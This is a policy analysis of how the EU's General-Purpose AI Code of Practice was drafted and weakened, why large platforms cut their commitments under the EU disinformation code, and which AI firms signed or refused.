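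A civil society group that wanted to change particular measures was probably better off staying in the drafting process. The chairs did not need any such group's consent, so a group that left gave up its chance to comment and gained little beyond some publicity. Outside critics could not block the first disinformation code in 2018 either, but they could formally object together through the Sounding Board, which published a unanimous opinion against the text. The AI code's procedure had no equivalent, so its critics could only send separate comments, write open letters or leave.

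## Did the AI code get weaker from draft to draft?

The chairs of the AI code had weakened it on most of the disputed points by March 2025. The final version, in July, restored some of what they had cut. It did not restore the key performance indicators, and it ended up with no measure on training data from third parties. Firms had asked for several of the changes, but some of their arguments had a basis in the AI Act, and they lost a few disputes that mattered to them.

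### The final text

The code has 12 commitments in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters contain one commitment each and apply to all providers of general-purpose models, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The safety and security chapter contains the other ten and applies only to what the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The chairs gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

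Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form with details about its model, such as size, training data, computing power and energy use. The provider gives some of this information to firms that build on the model and the rest to the AI Office on request.

The copyright chapter builds on a 2019 EU directive that lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights-holder has opted out. Signatories promise to have a copyright policy and to obey opt-outs, including those in robots.txt, a file listing pages that web crawlers should not visit. They also promise not to get around paywalls, to keep their crawlers off certain piracy sites, to guard against infringing outputs and to handle complaints.

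*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ten safety commitments. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it manages systemic risk and how much it will accept. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It also puts safety measures in and around the model and secures it against theft. It then sends the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model. The remaining commitments cover who inside the company is responsible for risk, how it reports serious incidents, and what it records and publishes.

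The number of commitments fell from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final code, mostly because the chairs merged them. For example, outside evaluation had its own commitment in the third draft and is now in an appendix to the safety chapter.

### The four versions side by side

| Issue | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
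|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main list of systemic risks | Six | Five | Four | The same four |
| Illegal large-scale discrimination | On the main list | On the main list | On a list "for potential consideration" | Off the main list, but providers must consider it |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | Providers "may identify" them | Providers "commit to considering" them | "For potential consideration" | Providers must consider them |
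| Third-party training data | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, and efforts to obtain and check "assurances" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about crawlers | No specific measure |
| Infringing outputs | "Reasonable downstream copyright measures" | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting | "Reasonable efforts" where a model infringes "repeatedly" | Technical safeguards, without the word "repeatedly" |
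| Key performance indicators | Planned | Dozens, many marked "potential" | None | None |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only for possible added risk or where the provider lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless a comparable model is already safe or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Public transparency on systemic risk | Publish frameworks and reports, with redactions | Publish these "or similar documents" | Only "where necessary" | Summaries, only where necessary |

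The second draft of the code was stricter than the first on several points, and most of the softening came in the third. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes the second draft's stronger focus on whether third-party datasets comply with copyright law.

Counting the listed risks also makes the early losses look larger than they were. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed the use of models to automate AI research as a separate risk. In the second draft, the chairs moved it under loss of human oversight. Discrimination was the only risk they took off the main list altogether.

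### Discrimination, privacy and democracy

In the second draft, signatories had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The chairs gave the example of a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products built with it. In the third draft, they moved discrimination to the list of optional risks, alongside privacy, freedom of expression and sexual abuse material. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words for discrimination to become optional.

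The chairs also narrowed the definition of manipulation risk, a change that got less attention. The definition included mass disinformation and loss of trust in the media in the first draft, and large-scale election interference in the second. In the third draft, it focused on distorting individuals' decisions, particularly over a series of exchanges with a model, and the chairs put risks to democratic processes on the optional list.

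In a note to the third draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs said they wanted to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. They considered some other risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

This is a reasonable legal argument. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a fairly primitive model can discriminate against job applicants. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems that employers use in recruitment.

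But the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that recital 110 of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The definition also covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", much like the chairs' earlier example of a model passing its bias on to many products. The chairs could have kept discrimination on the main list and limited it to cases like that one.

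In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) observed that the third draft's commitment on outside assessment applied only to systemic risks that providers had themselves identified. A provider that left an optional risk such as discrimination off its list would therefore not have needed an outsider to test for it. The groups also objected that the draft departed from an international scientific report on advanced AI, which accepts that such models pose risks to fundamental rights.

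The final text fixes part of this. The main list still contains only cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But signatories must also consider a wider set of possible risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and decide which are systemic for their model. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, but can still conclude that it is not a systemic risk for its model. The description of manipulation again refers to democratic processes.

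### Copyright

The important change to the copyright measures was in what a provider had to find out. A common summary, that "due diligence" became "reasonable efforts", is misleading because the first draft already qualified due diligence with "reasonable", and the second draft combined both expressions in one measure.

Suppose a provider buys a collection of news articles from a data broker. Under the second draft, the provider would have had to seek assurances about the articles' copyright status, whether the broker had lawful access to them, and whether the copying stayed within the legal exceptions, and then check whether those assurances were plausible. Without adequate assurances, it would have had to look at random samples of the articles.

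The third draft only required the provider to make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever collected the articles had used a crawler that obeys robots.txt. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* describes this as limiting the scope of the commitment. Under the European Commission's published text, checking the supplier's website could be enough. That check would reveal very little about a dataset copied from a pirate library, since a crawler can obey robots.txt on an illegal site too.

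The final chapter has no measure on third-party datasets. Signatories still need a policy for complying with copyright law, which applies to data they buy as much as to data they collect, but the code no longer specifies what they should check. This is probably the largest loss for rights-holders between the second draft and the final text.

Rights-holders objected most strongly to the measure on piracy sites. The second draft would have had providers take reasonable measures to avoid "widely known" piracy sites. The third draft covered only sites that a court or public authority in the EU or the wider European Economic Area had recognised as piracy sites. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish rights-holders' alliance Rättighetsalliansen, warned that there are so many pirate services, and court cases take so long, that AI companies could in effect train on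 almost any book, film or game without paying.

The warning about court delays is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. The code cannot make it legal to copy from a pirate site, and the chairs wrote in the third draft that the copyright section left copyright law unaffected. A rights-holder could still sue, though it would have had a harder time showing that the provider had broken a promise in the code. In the final text, the chairs removed the words "reasonable efforts" from this measure, so signatories must exclude the recognised sites. They kept the requirement that a court or authority recognise the site first.

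Rättighetsalliansen also objected that the third draft narrowed what rights-holders could complain about. They could now complain only that a signatory had broken its commitments, whereas the second draft had let them complain that a provider had used their works without permission. But the chairs removed an exemption for small companies at the same time, and in the final text they added a duty to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

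People who want stronger copyright criticised the third draft, and so did COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and often opposes them. Its *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the text a "mixed bag" and criticises its lack of copyright transparency. The second draft committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, but from the third draft on, the chairs only encouraged them to do so.

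The measure on infringing outputs regained more of its strength. In the second draft, it addressed overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training data so closely that it can reproduce that data. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising works to the extent that it "repeatedly" produced infringing outputs. The final text commits signatories to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards and drops the condition that infringement be repeated.

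### Indicators, outside testing and publication

The second draft had dozens of key performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a provider had carried out a measure. They varied greatly in quality. One was the percentage of certain commitments for which the provider had written down procedures, with a target of 100%. A firm with poor safety practices could meet that target by writing a long document. Others would have been more useful, such as one for giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request.

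The chairs dropped all the indicators in the third draft. In the version the European Commission published, they said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told participants not to expect indicators in the final code. They moved the content of a few copyright indicators into the measures themselves. The AI Act calls for indicators only "as appropriate", so the chairs were free to leave them out. But signatories are harder to compare without common indicators. The 2022 disinformation code does have indicators, though many are weak.

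The commitment to outside evaluation got weaker between the first and second drafts. In the first draft, the chairs wanted sufficient independent testing before release. Some participants then argued for stricter rules, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. The second draft contained a fairly weak compromise. A provider needed outside evaluators only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself.

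The third draft made outside assessment the normal rule, with an exception for sufficiently safe models. The final text keeps both the rule and the exception, although some providers wanted outside testing to be voluntary. It also exempts providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, as long as they started looking early enough. This second exception could become a loophole if few qualified evaluators exist.

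The chairs also made the rules on serious incidents more precise. The second draft required signatories to report incidents without undue delay, as the Act does, but left them to judge what that meant. They were to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, and the draft's examples left out breaches of fundamental rights. The final text sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, and includes breaches of fundamental rights.

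Public transparency became weaker and stayed that way. The first draft would have required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with some redactions. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chairs acknowledged in the third draft that publishing such documents was already "common practice in the industry", so the final commitment requires less than many providers were doing voluntarily. The AI Office still receives the full reports, so the change mainly hurts outside researchers and the public.

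### The firms' legal argument

Firms and their lawyers argued from the start that the chairs were going beyond the AI Act. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft "introduces new obligations not included in the AI Act".

The drafts went further than the Act on some points. The first draft required providers to send the AI Office their safety reports before making the decisions those reports covered, particularly the decision to release a model. The Act does not require approval before release, and firms worried that an early report would turn into a request for permission. The Act also does not require providers to publish their risk reports.

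However, the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and leaves most of the detail to a code. Almost any specific test would be absent from the Act, so its absence can't by itself show that the chairs exceeded their task. It is better to ask whether a measure helps a provider fulfil a duty that the Act does contain. Outside evaluation fairly clearly does, because recital 114 mentions independent external testing as one option. Checking third-party data does too, because the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole.

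### Did lobbying cause the changes?

A change that matches a firm's demand may have had another cause. The chairs may have had legal doubts of their own, or found a measure impractical, or heard the same objection from an academic. Providers had better access to the chairs than other participants did, but that doesn't show which of their arguments succeeded.

The best evidence is in the second draft, where the chairs added notes explaining many of their changes. In the text published by the European Commission, they named providers' concerns as a reason for changes in at least four places:

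- Providers worried that sending a model report to the AI Office early might suggest a need for approval, so the chairs made it due when the model goes on the market.
- They feared that mandatory outside assessments could lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime", so the chairs set out when a provider could do without one.
- They thought that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the chairs allowed shorter documents in their place.
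- They objected that no clear standards existed for estimating the computing power used in training, so the chairs tied the estimates to standards where these exist.

These notes settle the question for those four changes, because the drafters explained in them why they changed the text. The notes don't show that the changes were wrong. The concern about approval, for example, was based on a correct reading of the Act.

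The chairs' explanations need checking against the drafts. They eased the rules on publication by letting firms publish a model card or system card, which firms usually release with a new model anyway. In the note on publication, however, the chairs say they eased the rules by allowing firms to redact sensitive commercial information, which the first draft already allowed in almost the same words.

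The evidence on discrimination is less direct. The identical wording from Google and Microsoft suggests that they coordinated or copied from a common source, but it doesn't show that they persuaded the chairs. The chairs gave a serious legal reason for removing discrimination from the main list in March. But the Act's definition of systemic risk hadn't changed since December, when they used it to choose a main list that included discrimination, so the law alone can't explain why they changed their minds when they did.

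Something else in those weeks must have led to the change. The obvious explanation is the firms' comments, but the Commission could also have prompted it, since it cleared every draft and had already questioned whether the list of risks belonged in the code. The firms' demand probably contributed, but people outside the drafting team probably can't say how much.

Feasibility explains some changes better than others. Few organisations could competently test the most advanced models in 2024, and the chairs listed this shortage among the providers' concerns about outside assessment. Feasibility explains less well why the measure on third-party data was dropped. Under the second draft, providers already did not have to check datasets work by work and only had to make reasonable and proportionate efforts. If the measure was still too demanding, the chairs could have limited it to large purchases.

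Other participants also won changes. The chairs added details on whistleblower protection to the second draft because various stakeholders had asked for them, but cut most of these details from the third. Industry capture alone does not easily explain why the rules on fundamental rights and infringing outputs became stricter after March, when providers were still meeting the chairs and could still threaten not to sign.

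### What the lawmakers thought

The strongest political objection to the third draft came in a March 2025 letter from current and former MEPs. They argued that the draft made it voluntary to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and so narrowed a law that the legislature had already agreed. CDT's joint letter cites an MLex news report that legislators had expressed "great concern".

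The MEPs were right that the third draft put those risks on the optional list. A code cannot amend the Act, and the chairs had written in the preamble that a gap in the code did not release providers from their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. But signatories would naturally treat the code as a complete list of what they had to do, and the Commission planned to focus its enforcement on whether they followed it, so in practice optional risks could easily have gone unchecked.

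The MEPs had negotiated the law, so they could speak with some authority about what they had meant by systemic risk. Their account is not conclusive, though, because courts interpret the words the legislature adopted, and the negotiators had accepted a definition awkwardly limited to "high-impact capabilities".

After the code came out in July, the lead MEPs on the Act said the final text "retains core protections". Their opinion carries some weight because they had sharply criticised the previous version, and it fits the changes to the rules on fundamental rights. But the endorsement is limited, because a text can keep its core protections and still lose useful ones, such as the checks on third-party data.

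### The dispute over energy reporting

An official inquiry examined one possible gap between the code and the Act. The Act requires providers to document their models' energy consumption. If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing resources they used.

The second draft followed this rule and would also have made providers report where their hardware was, what mix of energy it used and the estimated emissions from training. The Act doesn't require those extra items, so the chairs had a legal reason to leave them out of the final form.

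The final form has an exception that is harder to explain this way. A signatory may leave out the energy figure for training if it cannot estimate it because a supplier of hardware or computing power has not provided critical information. It must then state what information is missing. A firm that rents computing power from a cloud company and never sees the electricity bill could easily lack that information.

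There is a practical case for the exception, since a figure based on guesses about someone else's data centre could be badly wrong. But the Act already allowed an estimate based on computing resources when data is missing, and providers have to document those resources anyway. A rough estimate with an explanation of its limits seems closer to what the Act requires than no figure.

An MEP raised the discrepancy with the Commission, which replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The MEP then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. She opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the energy issue, explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code, and meet her office by 20 March 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

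The Commission's reply is only partly convincing. The Commission cannot rewrite a voluntary code by itself, which is what the MEP had suggested. But the adequacy assessment was supposed to establish whether the code covered the duties in the Act, and one of those duties is documenting energy use. It is hard to see how anyone could judge the code adequate without checking how it handles that duty.

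Anjinho still described the inquiry as ongoing in spring 2026. She had also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code general validity, but that question became largely obsolete when the legislature deleted the provision in July 2026. The energy question still matters to signatories because the code gives them no presumption of conformity. A provider that uses the exception follows the code but may still be breaking the Act.

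## Why did platforms drop commitments as the disinformation code gained legal force?

Twitter was the first large platform to leave the disinformation code altogether. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn, withdrew it in May 2023. The Commission had designated Twitter as a very large platform a month earlier, and the company's duties under the Digital Services Act were due to begin in August. Leaving the code did not exempt Twitter from those duties. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, immediately said so in public and promised to enforce the new law.

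The Commission has been investigating X, formerly Twitter, since December 2023, partly over its efforts to fight disinformation, according to Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The decision concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising repository and researchers' access to public data, which the Act itself regulates. It did not rely on the code, and the disinformation part of the investigation remained open. A case over Twitter's exit from the code would have been difficult anyway, because the code had no status under the Act in 2023.

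### The new forms of January 2025

The other large platforms stayed in the code but reduced their commitments. The preamble in the Transparency Centre's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* allowed this before the code came under the Act. Microsoft, Google, TikTok and Meta signed their new documents between 13 and 20 January 2025, and the Commission published them on 22 January. Weatherbed (2025), in *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube*, had already reported on 17 January that Google had told the EU it would not build fact-checks into Search or YouTube.

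The platforms dropped these commitments before audits began to cover the code that July, which ensured that no auditor would examine them.

Democracy Reporting International, a research group that has itself signed the code, compared the new documents of eleven services with those from 2022. It counted 132 items that a service could accept, made up of the code's 128 measures and four commitments that have no separate measures. The eleven services accepted a total of 845 items in 2022 and 581 in 2025, so the average per service fell by 31%, from 76.8 to 52.8.

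| Firm | Services counted | 2022 | 2025 | Items dropped | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | 122 | 55% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | 61 | 28% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | 42 | 37% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | 39 | 13% |

Microsoft alone accounts for nearly half of the reduction. Without its three services, the fall would have been 23%.

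The method has limits. It gives a promise to keep a website up to date the same weight as a promise to use fact-checkers' work. It also counts each service separately, so a measure that Meta drops for both Facebook and Instagram counts twice, while one that TikTok drops counts once. No platform could sensibly accept all 132 items, because some are meant for fact-checkers or researchers.

The study's totals look sound. TikTok's form contains the reported 72 accepted items, although LinkedIn's seems to contain 44 rather than the reported 47. The written summary is less accurate. It lists Microsoft among the firms that left every commitment on political advertising, but Microsoft's LinkedIn kept two measures in that area.

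Multiplying the study's averages by eleven gives the number of accepted items on each topic.

| Topic | 2022 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | 64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | 55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | 52% |
| Advertising placement | 73 | 45 | 38% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | 33% |
| Manipulation, such as fake accounts | 47 | 42 | 11% |
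| Running the code (website, task force, reporting) | 355 | 308 | 13% |

More than half of the items the platforms still accept are in the last row. Without that row, the number of accepted items fell by 44%, so the overall drop of 31% understates how much the platforms cut from the substance of the code.

### Bans on political advertising

Google, TikTok and LinkedIn said that most measures on political advertising no longer applied to them, because they had banned such advertising or were about to. This is partly convincing, since a platform without political advertisements has nothing to label or archive. The commitment to agree on a common definition had also lost most of its purpose, because an EU regulation of March 2024 now provides one.

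But to enforce its ban, a platform must still decide which advertisements are political. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. Commitment 5 partly addresses this, because signatories promise to apply a consistent approach and to make clear how far they allow political advertising.

LinkedIn bans political advertising but still accepted Commitment 5, and used the form to describe what the ban covers. It also kept a measure on reporting advertisements that may break its rules. Google and TikTok could have done the same, but TikTok (2025) promised only to "endeavour" to keep publishing figures on how it enforces its ban.

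Google's timing was also odd, because it dropped the measures while it could still carry political advertisements. Google (2025) wrote in its form that it would stop offering political advertising in the EU before the new regulation began to apply in October 2025.

The bans explain only a small part of the reductions. Even if we exclude all items on political advertising, the number of accepted items still fell by 28%.

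### Out of proportion to the risk

LinkedIn made the fullest argument that the measures were disproportionate. In its form, LinkedIn (2025) described itself as a professional network whose members post under their real names, in front of colleagues and possible employers. It rated its "residual" risks to elections, public health and public security as "Low". It concluded that it did not need the measures on fact-checking, media literacy or data for researchers beyond what it already did.

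Democracy Reporting International called this inconsistent with LinkedIn's own risk assessment of August 2024. In that assessment, the company had rated election misinformation as "likely" and its severity as "critical", which made the overall risk "high".

The two risk ratings may not contradict each other. The "high" rating probably describes the risk before LinkedIn applies its safeguards, while residual risk is what remains afterwards. But LinkedIn's assessment lists external fact-checkers and a collection of fact-checking resources among those safeguards. If the residual risk is low partly because LinkedIn works with fact-checkers, the low rating is a poor reason for refusing to commit to keep working with them.

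A low risk on LinkedIn can also become a serious one elsewhere. The study cites a BBC report about a LinkedIn post after the fatal stabbings at a children's dance class in the UK in July 2024. The post falsely described the suspect as an illegal immigrant, spread to other platforms and contributed to riots. This is only one case, but LinkedIn's real names and professional audience did not stop the false claim from spreading.

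LinkedIn also argued that it has no use for fact-checking labels because it removes disinformation. Removal does go further than a label, but someone must first establish that the post is false, and Commitment 31 covers the use of fact-checks in a platform's internal "processes" as well as in what users see.

Microsoft argued instead that many of the measures were designed for social networks, where users post and share content, and that its search engine, Bing, hosts no such content. This is a good reason for refusing a measure on viral sharing, and Google gave the same reason for Search. It is less convincing for the commitments on manipulative behaviour, AI-generated content and media literacy. Microsoft rejected all three as unsuited to search or to what Bing does, but Google accepted them for Search.

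In Bing's form, Microsoft marked several refusals as "unchanged", including one on accounts that move between platforms, which the study wrongly treats as new. Bing kept two measures that Google Search refused, both on showing users how trustworthy a source is.

Google gave the shortest explanation for leaving the fact-checking chapter. It wrote that the measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable", a phrase from the code's preamble, and that Search and YouTube offered users other ways to judge whether information was accurate. The Commission would need to know whether these alternatives work as well as fact-checks, but a reader can't tell from the form because Google did not name any of them there.

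### Too vague to audit

LinkedIn also objected to the audits themselves, arguing that an auditor needs a fixed limit to test against, while much of the code depends on circumstances. It cited the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to do certain things "without undue delay". LinkedIn had to choose a single time limit for every case, although a delay that is excusable during a natural disaster may not be at other times. It expected the same problem with terms in the code such as "media literacy", "best practices" and "safe design practices".

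LinkedIn also complained that its auditor counted trivial faults as failures. The company said this created a "perfection standard" and forced its managers to spend time on recommendations that did little to reduce real risk.

LinkedIn was describing its experience of an audit, and the code does contain a lot of loose wording. But LinkedIn's main example comes from the Act, which it cannot opt out of. The difficulty is with the audit system in general, and the code was the part LinkedIn could avoid.

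Democracy Reporting International adds that the code should be easier to audit than the Act, because its measures come with indicators. For example, a platform reports how many times users saw its media literacy campaign and how they responded. An auditor can check these figures fairly easily, but they are weak evidence of whether users got better at spotting false claims.

Platforms also have considerable control over how auditors read the code. Under the preamble, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and these may differ between firms. Meta (2025) announced that it would define the benchmarks and thresholds before each audit, and it kept more measures for Facebook and Instagram than any other platform did. The arrangement is lenient, since a firm that sets its own benchmarks should rarely fail, but it means that vague wording did not force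 LinkedIn to leave.

Measure 1.1, on policies that keep advertising away from disinformation, illustrates these reasons. Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn all declined it. Google objected that the wording could require unreasonable steps. Meta wrote that its policies remained in force but that it could not supply the accompanying figure. TikTok was still working on "defunding" misinformation and hoped to accept the measure when practicable. LinkedIn called it disproportionate and too vague. All four said they were acting against disinformation anyway, but none would accept an audit of this measure.

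The requirement to report the figure that Meta could not supply was one of the improvements made in 2022, but a firm that lacked the figure now dropped the whole measure, including the promise to have a policy.

Some measures had defects. Under Commitment 27, platforms would have developed and funded an independent body to vet researchers who want access to data. Every platform dropped it, and most said it overlapped with the Act's own rules on access for researchers, which the Commission was about to spell out in a separate legal act. Meta and TikTok declined to help build a shared collection of fact-checks because the firms had never agreed how to fund it. TikTok found that the industry's advertising certification schemes did not check for disinformation, so a certificate would have proved little about how a platform handled it.

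Other reasons were close to circular. TikTok declined a measure on labels and warnings because it "does not currently use labelling or warning systems".

### Promises with conditions attached

The 26 fact-checking items that survived belong to Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and all of them come with a reservation or a condition.

TikTok was prepared to accept its share "on the condition that other Signatories providing similar services do likewise". Fact-checking costs money, and a platform that pays for it while its rivals don't is at a small disadvantage. If every platform had made the same offer, the condition could have kept them all committed.

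In a code where each firm chooses its own commitments, though, the condition mostly makes it easier for one withdrawal to lead to another. TikTok also did not say what counts as a similar service. YouTube is an obvious candidate, and Google had withdrawn it from the fact-checking chapter two days before TikTok signed. If YouTube counts, the condition had already failed, yet TikTok still entered "Yes" next to the measures. TikTok can apparently decide for itself when the condition matters, and an auditor would have trouble determining exactly what it had promised.

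Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures but noted that they covered its "current practices" in the EU and that it would review them in light of its announcement of 7 January 2025. On that day, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, Meta ended its work with independent fact-checkers in the United States in favour of a system like X's Community Notes. In its form, Meta mentions Community Notes as a change that could lead it to alter its subscription.

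This reservation also affects measures outside the fact-checking chapter. Meta dropped measures on safe design and on fact-checking labels because they would "overlap entirely" with its fact-checking commitments and complicate the audit. It also cited those commitments to explain why it did not need tools for checking where content came from or how trustworthy a source was. If Meta later gives up fact-checking in Europe, its reason for refusing these other measures will be gone, but the code would not oblige it to take them up again.

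The European Fact-Checking Standards Network warned in its *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) that Meta's "precarious agreement" could lower the bar for other platforms. The network's members have a financial interest here, because many of them depend on money from platforms. But TikTok had practically confirmed the warning in writing.

Firms also narrowed some of the measures they kept. Google accepted the measures on manipulative behaviour on the understanding that approximate figures would be enough. Meta said it did not expect to supply every indicator for every type of manipulation.

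### Audits, politics or bad drafting?

The prospect of audits best explains the timing. The text had hardly changed since 2022, so any vague phrases were already there when the platforms first accepted it. The main change was that an independent auditor would now test the commitments. LinkedIn, Meta and Microsoft raised auditing as a problem in their forms. Google was less direct, but in a March 2025 report in the Transparency Centre it linked its revised subscription to the code's move under the Digital Services Act.

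This explanation only partly fits the differences between services. WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International describes as in principle outside the Act's scope, each dropped three items, or about 9%, but they had accepted few to begin with. Microsoft Advertising made the deepest cut, 57%, which is harder to explain. In its form, Microsoft (2025) kept a reporting measure meant for services that are not very large platforms, which suggests that it did not expect the yearly audit to apply. Microsoft may have wanted one policy for all its services, or may have decided that the code was no longer worth the work.

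American politics is the more popular explanation. Mark Zuckerberg attacked European rules as "censorship" when he announced the end of fact-checking in the US, and Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, the day Meta signed its form. Vice-President JD Vance criticised the Digital Services Act in Paris in February, too late to have influenced the forms, but firms could have foreseen the new administration's attitude after the November election.

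If politics had been the main cause, however, Meta should have cut the most, but it cut the least. Microsoft cut the most without any comparable public quarrel with the EU. The political explanation fits Meta's reservation better, since the reservation refers directly to the January announcement. It also fits TikTok's condition indirectly, through Meta's reservation. Politics may also explain why the firms were not more worried about the Commission's reaction.

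Bad drafting explains some of the withdrawals, particularly from Commitment 27 and the shared collection of fact-checks. But platforms had helped to write these measures, and the task force existed partly to repair them. Firms mostly withdrew from the defective measures instead of fixing them, though Microsoft offered to help redraft the commitment on AI-generated content to suit Bing. The fact-checkers' network called it "incongruous" that platforms had accepted the measures while they were voluntary and backed out as the code gained legal force.

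The audits were probably the main reason platforms dropped commitments, though defects in the text also gave them some respectable reasons and politics made the decision easier. A firm can accept an ambitious but loosely worded promise if the worst consequence of breaking it is a critical report. Once an auditor has to issue a formal opinion on that promise, a careful lawyer will advise against making it, even if the firm intends to carry on as before. The co-head of LinkedIn's compliance team for the Digital Services Act signed its form, and TikTok's legal director for Europe signed off on TikTok's.

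The cuts therefore do not directly measure how much less the platforms do about disinformation, and several firms insisted that their policies would stay in place. But the public certainly lost the commitments, along with the figures and the outside check that came with them.

The Commission assessed the code on the basis of the revised subscriptions, so it could have withheld its endorsement until the platforms restored some commitments. Instead, it endorsed the code three weeks after publishing the subscription forms. A refusal might have achieved little, since it would have left the platforms with a voluntary code and no audits, which would have suited some of them. An EU official quoted by Digital Journal admitted that if Meta wanted to withdraw from its commitments, "we cannot force them to stay".

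### Subscriptions since then

The subscriptions seem to have changed little since January 2025. Microsoft's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation September 2025 Report* (2025) shows that Bing was still reporting under the same subscription document that autumn. LinkedIn's *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation March 2026 Report* (2026) lists the same measures on users and researchers as its January 2025 form. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all reported on the second half of 2025, the first period after the code became auditable, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026). Unlike X, all four were still signatories then.

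Meta and TikTok had also not entirely given up fact-checking in Europe by the summer of 2026. In July a false rumour spread on social media that the border at Ceuta, a Spanish territory in north Africa, was open, and tens of thousands of people rushed there. The EU pressed the two companies to do more, according to the Jakarta Post's *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026). *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they agreed to fact-check misinformation about the border after nearly 100 people had died. Both firms had already accepted fact-checking measures under the code, but it took a disaster and direct pressure from the EU to get this agreement.

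The number of signatories grew from 34 in June 2022 to 42 in February 2025, while the large platforms were reducing their commitments. According to *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026), the French group QuotaClimat signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation and was the first member to specialise in climate information. Growth in membership is therefore a poor guide to how much the code requires of the companies it was mainly written for.

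## Which AI firms signed, which refused, and what leverage does refusal give?

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole AI code and xAI had signed one chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists most of the large Western developers as signatories, but not Meta or any Chinese developer.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
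| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Met the chairs, or reportedly had an invitation to, but are not on the list | Adobe, Alibaba, Apple, Hugging Face, Midjourney |

Published counts of the signatories differ. Euronews reported 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025, and some writers give 24. The figures probably come from different dates, because the Commission updates the list as it confirms signatures and a signatory can withdraw at any time. Including xAI also changes the count by one. At least four of the original companies must have left the list, and more if any of the current ones joined later. It is unclear whether they withdrew or the Commission removed them, for instance because they had no model of their own on the market.

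The total is a poor measure of the code's reach because most of the commitments are in the safety chapter, which matters mainly to a few companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted that chapter. In August 2026, Bertuzzi still described Meta as the "notable exception" among leading Western laboratories (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

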